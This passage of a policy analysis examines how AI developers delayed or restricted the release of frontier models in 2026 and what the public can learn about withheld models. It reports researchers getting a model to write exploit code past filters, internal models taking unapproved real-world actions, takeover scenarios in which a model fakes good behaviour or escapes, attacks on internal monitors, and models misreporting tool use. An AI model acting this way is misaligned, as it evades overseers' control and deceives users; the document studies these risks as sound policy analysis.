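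She doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. A new technique might also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience adapting to new weapons but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

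### How long a buffer lasts

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap varies by model. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. The index measures general ability, so a developer that concentrated on hacking might catch up sooner in that field.

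Four months is far too short for most institutions to adapt, judging by the two to four years that schools, publishers and legislators took to respond to ChatGPT. Computer security moves faster, but by convention a researcher who finds a flaw gives the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. A fix that takes the full 90 days would use up three-quarters of a four-month buffer, and customers would still have to install it.

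Defenders can also keep moving to newer models, an advantage that a fixed deadline doesn't account for. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the British government believes capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that rate, attackers who relied on open-weight models would be about one doubling behind. Toner thinks a better model can partly protect against a weaker one, but only if defenders have built it into the software that people use.

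Withholding a model lengthens the buffer if other developers catch up mainly by training on its outputs, because they have to wait for the release. It gains much less time if they are limited by their own research and computing power. For Mythos, a four-month buffer would have ended in late June if it began when Anthropic's staff started using the model, in early August if it began with the limited release, and in early October if it began with the first public version. Anthropic expected more time, predicting on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

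### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note on the blog AI Futures Notes. In March, a misconfigured website system exposed information about the model before Anthropic had planned to announce it. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a version called Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme.

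Anthropic built Mythos as a general-purpose model, not a hacking tool, but a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. Software developers and criminals both begin by looking for those flaws, so a filter that stops criminals may also stop developers. Anthropic had no safeguard it considered strong enough to separate the two groups, so it decided to choose who could use the model.

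Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote in the title of *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting Mythos to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

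Restricting a model to chosen users works only if nobody else can get access to it. On the day the programme began, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the security of frontier AI companies at about the third of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A system at this level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a capable state. The attackers with the most resources may therefore be the first to obtain a withheld model.

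### What the head start achieved

After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, gives some examples. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

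Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. It flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Far fewer of the serious ones reached the people who could fix them, and fewer still had a fix by 22 May:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
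| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were also high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Across all levels of severity, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. The Alliance includes the 1,596 in the 10,000 flaws that the partners found, but Anthropic counts them separately. Anthropic did not say in its update how many flaws partners had fixed in their own products.

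The figures are low partly because most of the reports were less than 90 days old. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But several maintainers said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic concluded that checking, reporting and fixing flaws, rather than finding them, now limits progress in software security.

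Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows. If criminals have a similar model, a customer who installs updates once a month is exposed until the next update. Giving defenders a head start can therefore leave some people less safe for a while if the updates don't reach them quickly.

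Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, and that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy prevented outsiders from checking most of its results. Some evidence came from other organizations. Mozilla's fixes are public, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. The comparison between Firefox versions is less informative, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

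Defenders also did a lot of this work with public models. Business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool with the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They moved faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. Limited access to Mythos helped defenders find flaws that weaker models would have missed, but many organisations were constrained mainly by a shortage of staff who could fix them.

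Access was also uneven. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were poorly represented among the first partners. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from these sectors. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's roughly 200 organisations were at most about 0.2% of that number.

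A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, so the number of partners understates how many people the programme protected. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and nobody in the programme was checking the old equipment that only the hospital uses. Major organisations disclosed a record number of flaws in June 2026, which clearly showed the effect of AI on large software makers. Small organisations made much less visible progress over the same period.

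### The first public version and the government's order

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic was selling such a model less than three months after calling one too disruptive for the public.

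Anthropic managed this by accepting imprecise safeguards, after saying that it lacked ones that were both strong and precise enough. Smaller AI systems examine each request, and those that look risky go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set these filters to catch many harmless requests as well, and users complained. It had also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch. This suggests that it could have released a similar version earlier if it had put more staff on the filters sooner, although outside testers would have needed time to attack them.

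The release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

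The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not keep anything new from attackers. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of the evidence against its product, but its claim is specific enough for others to test.

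The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the limited release was meant to help. A set of American organisations got it back after the government gave its approval on 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait longer. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also rejected ordinary programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

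### GPT-5.6 and the later releases

Two White House offices had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government did so because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic had expected many companies to reach this level in 6 to 12 months, and at least one did within four weeks of that prediction.

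OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a scheme for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was cooperating for now but did not want such a process to become the default, because it kept the best tools from users, developers and companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) dates the public release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That left time for extra testing but far too little for a power company to replace its software.

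In August, OpenAI slowed the release of another model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was "critical", the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI announced it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The same day, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners.

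Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes Fable as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that limit it in cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so most users lose little. Security teams and biologists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview in April. A temporary head start for about 50 organisations had become a permanent system of access by application.

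### Whether release caused the harm feared

Fable 5 had been public for three days before the order, and on 30 June Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The bypasses reported by then were minor. Anthropic later released two stronger versions, which it probably would not have done if criminals had used the first in a catastrophic attack. This is only modest evidence that the guarded release was safe enough, because skilled attackers hide their methods and the harm might appear late.

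Fable's release does not show that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos without safeguards in April. The public never received the part of the model that worried Anthropic most, and defenders had two months to find flaws before anyone else could use even the guarded version. For hacking, the adaptation buffer lasts until attackers can use a model of similar ability whose filters they can remove, so it continued after Fable's release.

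The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, came from models that were not yet public. Fortune (2026) reports that models in internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI took actions in the outside world that nobody had approved. Waiting longer before a public release would not have prevented this, and might have lengthened the testing period, when such incidents can happen.

### The pause of November 2026

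On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

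The employees know the models better than outsiders do, but they spoke anonymously, and the more than two dozen who spoke are a small part of two large companies. Their fears also went beyond misuse. A filter can block a customer's request to hack a bank, but it does much less to stop a model that tries to break out of the system it runs on.

Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Fable 5.2 stayed on sale. Amodei tied the end of the pause to better filters against misuse, without setting a date.

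Amodei also delayed the training of the next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Several headlines conflated the two measures, but they have opposite effects on the gap between internal and public models. The release pause lets the gap grow, while the training delay limits it by slowing the development of internal models.

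Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion, rose in price after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If holding models back does not hurt a company's share price, investor pressure, one of the forces that has kept release lags short, may be weaker than it seemed. One day's trading is weak evidence for this, especially as Anthropic still had one of the strongest public models to sell.

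### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* appeared in late June 2026, while the government was restricting both Fable and GPT-5.6. It recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its author calls this view tentative and thinks that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

The argument concerns an AI takeover, in which a model with harmful goals, or one loyal to a few people, gains control of society. A company first uses a model internally to do AI research. That model helps build a more capable successor, which might be able to take over once it is widely used. If the company waits until just before release to check the successor, the earlier model has already influenced its goals. The successor might also be able to fake good behaviour during tests, persuade the company to release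 it, or escape. The company would also face pressure from rivals and customers to release it. On this view, a company should take precautions before it hands its research over to a model.

Besides leaving the public and most officials behind, delay lets a few people control abilities that nobody else has. Outside researchers can't study the strongest models or use them to work on safety, and society loses tools that could help people reason and coordinate. The author thinks giving access to a few partners recovers only a small part of what is lost, because it takes broad use to reveal a model's true abilities and make people aware of them.

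According to the note, the effect of delay on misuse is good in the near term, unclear over the next one to five years, and probably bad in the long run. Defenders might do best if developers permanently kept every public model well behind the internal ones, but this would be expensive and would require discipline. If one company then stopped holding back, or a delay ended suddenly, there would be a large jump in the capabilities of public models.

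The attack on Hugging Face and a model that Anthropic called only "Model 2" both support the note's concern about internal use. Anthropic disclosed the model in August, and its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many experimental versions, and its improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the one Mythos had brought. Even so, a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover Model 2.

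The concern about power also has some basis. Anthropic chose the 50 organisations that could first use its best tool to inspect the world's software, and the US government approved the first users of GPT-5.6. Both lists favoured large or well-connected organisations. Nobody has shown that a partner abused its early access, but companies left out had no obvious way to appeal.

The prediction about jumps fits the Mythos case less well. While Anthropic withheld Mythos, people kept getting better models, including Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and GPT-5.5 a week later. Fable 5 arrived 15 weeks after Mythos went into internal use. The note counts Mythos as unreleased after four months, which is true of the unrestricted version, but the public had already used the same underlying model for three days and got it back on 1 July. A delay of this length, with other releases in between, did not leave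 society facing a year of progress at once, though a longer pause by several companies could.

### Replies, and why biology differs

Defenders of delay can answer that a company could release only some of a model's abilities. With Fable, the public got nearly all of a new model's general ability but not the part most useful to criminals. People could still learn how capable AI had become, and outside researchers could study it. This meets much of the objection as long as the filters work. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on this approach, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

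A delay can also be a useful first step. According to the note, stopping a release may make it easier to slow internal use or development later, but people who support it for that reason should say so. Anthropic provided a small example when it paused a release and also delayed training. This only partly meets the note's condition, because the company still uses its existing models internally.

Public release also speeds up rival developers. The author considers this perhaps the largest drawback but thinks the benefits outweigh it, without estimating either. Someone who believes that copying is the main reason open-weight models lag so briefly could reasonably conclude the opposite, because a release would then use up the time that defenders need.

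The strongest reason for treating some capabilities differently is that biological defences take longer to deploy than software patches. A software maker can copy a patch to millions of machines within hours, but a vaccine has to be designed, trialled, manufactured, distributed and given to people before it can protect them. Four months of early access would let a browser maker fix hundreds of flaws but would not be enough time to vaccinate a country. *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers it plausible that biological capabilities will make a jump like that of Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warns that this could be especially destabilising because threat detection and countermeasures both take longer to scale up.

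Defenders in biology also have less need for a model's dangerous capabilities. A programmer fixing a flaw has to know exactly what an attacker would know, but someone stockpiling masks or improving a hospital's ventilation does not need instructions for making a pathogen. As the note points out, refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology than in computer security. Vaccine researchers are an exception, and Anthropic had to loosen Fable 5's biology filters because they blocked too much legitimate work. It now lets life scientists apply for fuller access.

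A delay before public release has different uses in computer security and biology. In computer security, many defenders need access to the model quickly, and withholding it from the public becomes less useful once the main software makers have caught up. In biology, developers have good reason to restrict the dangerous knowledge for much longer while releasing the rest of the model. Governments have to start work on vaccines, DNA screening and protective equipment before a model with the feared ability exists, because open-weight models are four months behind, which leaves no time to start afterwards.

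## What the public can learn about models it cannot use

A government that stockpiles protective equipment before a dangerous model exists is acting on information alone. If other institutions could also prepare this way, a company might give society time to adapt by publishing what its best models can do, while keeping the models themselves private. Whether this works depends on what the company publishes and who has to act on it.

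### Mathematical proofs

A proof is unusually good evidence about a model that only its developer can use, because readers can check the proof without trusting the developer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), members of the Lean community independently compiled the proof and it passed.

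A month earlier, the leading mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people working with AI would solve the problem around 2050. One published result showed that his forecast was wrong by more than two decades. But a proof is evidence only of a model's best work. Outsiders cannot learn from it how many other problems the model failed to solve, and they can learn little about whether the model could defraud a bank or replace an accountant.

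OpenAI published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports on a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions, most of whom had answered by then. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic job.

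These answers are weak evidence of how published results alone affect people, because many of the respondents were using AI themselves. DeepTech reports that about 17% of them spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, and many paid for it because they feared falling behind. The survey also began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people were probably more likely to answer.

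In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely less on published papers when they hire and train mathematicians, and more on talks, oral exams and collaborative work. Like a supervised exam, this approach would keep working however good the next model is. But they were responding to models that can already produce a decent result within an hour, so this is also adaptation to AI that mathematicians have already seen in use.

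### A prepared disclosure

Anthropic took more care in publishing a result that could have caused a panic. Its unreleased models had found a new attack on structured lattices, the mathematical basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November.

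A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why an attack that sounded serious was not a practical threat. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which here means that the number of steps grows roughly like

n^(c log n)

where n is the size of each structured component and c is a constant that depends on how many components there are. If an attack takes exponential time, doubling n squares the number of steps. With the new attack, doubling n from 256 to 512 only raises the number of steps to the power of about 1.3, so larger components add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

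However, the standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. At the sizes in use, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still impractical.

On the day of publication, people responsible for computer systems could read the panel's recommendation to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography and choose the highest security level each application can support. Three days later, on 3 December, NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

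Anthropic had done something similar in the summer with HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Anthropic writes that a researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, told its designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them. The industry newsletter zkSecurity reports that the finding led to HAWK's removal from NIST's selection process. If so, information about the model's work kept a weak method from becoming a standard without anyone at NIST needing to use the model.

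CIRG also asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. This would provide some of the information that published reports of successful attacks leave out. Cryptographers can treat a model's failure to break a code as evidence of security only if they know how much effort went into the attempt.

### Weaknesses the companies did not describe

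Anthropic and OpenAI had also found cryptographic weaknesses that they kept from the public. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, but did not name the affected methods.

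Outsiders tried to work this out from guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) had published for operators of classified systems. Filippo Valsorda maintains a widely used cryptographic library. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he inferred from the methods the guidance told operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautioned that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure. He noted that people had taken the same guidance to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended.

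Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was affected too, but Valsorda thought it might work as a temporary solution. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported on the warning as bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit curve, hit a two-year low. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly, which would cost more and could take important systems offline.

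This secrecy left most people guessing, while skilled attackers could interpret the NSA's guidance as well as Valsorda could. The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, because someone who knows that an algorithm is weak may still be far from knowing how to break it. But if the companies had named the affected algorithms, defenders would have known what to replace first. Attackers already knew where to look, if Valsorda was right.

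The attack in the lattice papers was harmless in practice, so the calmer response to them does not prove that full publication is always better. In both cases, though, defenders could act without using the model. They had to replace old encryption with new, and the new standards already existed.

The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the adaptation buffer has already passed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. They may therefore need almost seven months from their announcement, even though they are among the best-informed companies in the world. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months in general ability, although they may take longer to catch up in cryptography.

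### Company reports on internal models

Companies could report regularly on the models they use internally, even when those models have not discovered anything. The law already requires some of this. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out the main duties:

- **California's SB 53** requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
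- **New York's RAISE Act** requires a similar framework and confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.
- **The EU's code of practice** for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how the company has used each model, including in developing other models. Companies have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on how severe it is.

Regulators thus hear about internal models a few times a year, while the public mostly gets descriptions of companies' procedures. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a company should disclose. Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the pace of model releases in 2026. Anthropic's public models have recently been two to three months behind its internal ones, so a report could arrive after the model it describes has gone on sale. Charnock and colleagues would require a new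 report every 90 days or whenever a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models, whichever comes first.

They suggest that companies begin by answering four questions. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards are in place? Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them? How many of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how? Only the first answer would help outsiders prepare for the next release. The other three would help them judge whether the company can control the models it already uses.

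Companies disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, and that it spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment before using it widely. But a company that reveals how much computing power it gives to internal models may prompt rivals to match that amount. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and evaluators in confidence.

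They acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify such reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This is less reassuring when a statement is accurate but misleading. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x.

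### Outside evaluators and redaction

The public learned of this difference because METR had read the private version. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator with access can correct a company's account, which readers of the public report cannot do. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, considered METR's findings significant because most information about AI's risks had come from the companies.

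But Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It could also share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike with the secret cryptographic weaknesses.

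Mowshowitz writes that the report led many people to expect faster progress, so METR's conclusions were enough for readers who already trusted it, even without the missing evidence. But a sceptic cannot check the reasoning, and a legislator who cites the report cannot answer questions about its basis. More detail would also help institutions adapt. For example, a university deciding what to teach programmers would learn more from a list of the tasks AI has taken over at Anthropic than from one figure for the overall speed-up.

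Anthropic has a serious reason to redact text, because it does not want to help its rivals, but this reason does not apply to a regulator who reads the full text in confidence. The regulator could also confirm publicly that the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

Giving evaluators access also helps the developer. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic can fix these without releasing the model to the public. A public release would probably not have revealed them, because customers do not use those systems.

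### Simulated deployment

OpenAI has developed a way to forecast, before releasing a model, how people's conversations with it will go. OpenAI announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

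The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models, spanning August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast of how common a kind of misbehaviour would be was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only forbidden content, such as some sexual material. For those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%. Models also had difficulty recognising the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional tests.

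The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Engineers may be able to reduce these differences.

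For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. But the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so simulation is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the last one.

But old conversations are a poorer guide after a large jump in capability, because people will ask a much stronger model for things they never asked its predecessor. If OpenAI had replayed its GPT-3 traffic in 2022, it would have seen mainly requests from developers and their customers, and would probably have missed how many students were about to ask for essays. The method also needs recent conversations with public models. The longer a company withholds its best models, the less those conversations resemble the ones people will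 have with the next release.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had sent only one message per week, a fault at that rate would have appeared 4,000 times weekly.

Companies can also use the method before internal deployment. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. Another AI model simulated the software tools, so the agents could not damage real systems. Such forecasts give a developer some warning before it hands its own work to a new model.

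Outside evaluators can use public collections of conversations instead of OpenAI's private records. With 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not cause the same failures as recent private ones. Evaluators still need the unreleased model to write the replies, so the public learns the results only if the developer or an evaluator publishes them.

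### Who needs to see for themselves

| Source of information | Who learns most | How soon | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published proofs | Mathematicians | When the company publishes | Rethink hiring and training |
| Prepared security disclosure | Standards agencies and software makers | Two weeks after experts saw the lattice drafts | Keep or replace a method |
| Company reports | Regulators | Up to three months | Judge the company's safeguards |
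| Outside evaluators | Regulators, and the public in part | Almost three months for Anthropic's August report | Check the company's account |
| Simulated deployment | The developer | Before release | Correct the model |

Sutskever objects that reading about an AI does not compare with watching one work. Tao's forecast supports him to some extent. If a leading mathematician could be so wrong about what AI would soon do in his own field, a head teacher who reads a table of test scores will probably do worse. But Tao could learn of his mistake from a published proof, without using the model that wrote it. People can also learn by seeing what others do with AI, as most of the Americans who became more concerned in 2023 must have done.

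His objection matters less for institutions that employ experts to act on technical facts. NIST could judge the lattice attack from the papers, and would have learned less from using the model. A regulator deciding whether a company can control its internal agents needs incident records and test results. Public access would not provide these, so the company would have to disclose them even if it released every model immediately.

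Teachers, small employers and families have to work out how AI changes their own lives, and nobody can write a report for each of them. They also find uses and problems that the developer did not think to describe. Few schools had changed their assignments before ChatGPT was released, despite earlier warnings about machine-written text. Better reports would let specialists start preparing earlier, but most schools would probably still not start to adapt until their pupils could use the model.

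## Proposals to make public release a condition of internal use

Schools may have to wait months for a model that its developer is already using in research. In late 2026, several people proposed rules to restrict this internal use. Some would make the developer wait a fixed time before using a model internally, while others would make it wait until the public has the model.

### How each rule would work

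In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei notes that companies have long used AI for mundane work such as writing code to filter data. He wants to draw a line somewhere between that and models that build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding.

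Anthropic is trying a shorter version. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later ones. Amodei says the wait may get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) takes the difference between his advice and his company's practice as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace.

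The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had suggested a much longer wait in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group wanted to slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

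Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed period of safety testing before a company can use a model internally. Companies save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A company would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each checkpoint it wanted to use. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. This period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as a company needing a newly corrected model to counter one that is already doing damage.

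Wang would let the company keep training the model while it waits. She argues that if the rule also stopped training, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused.

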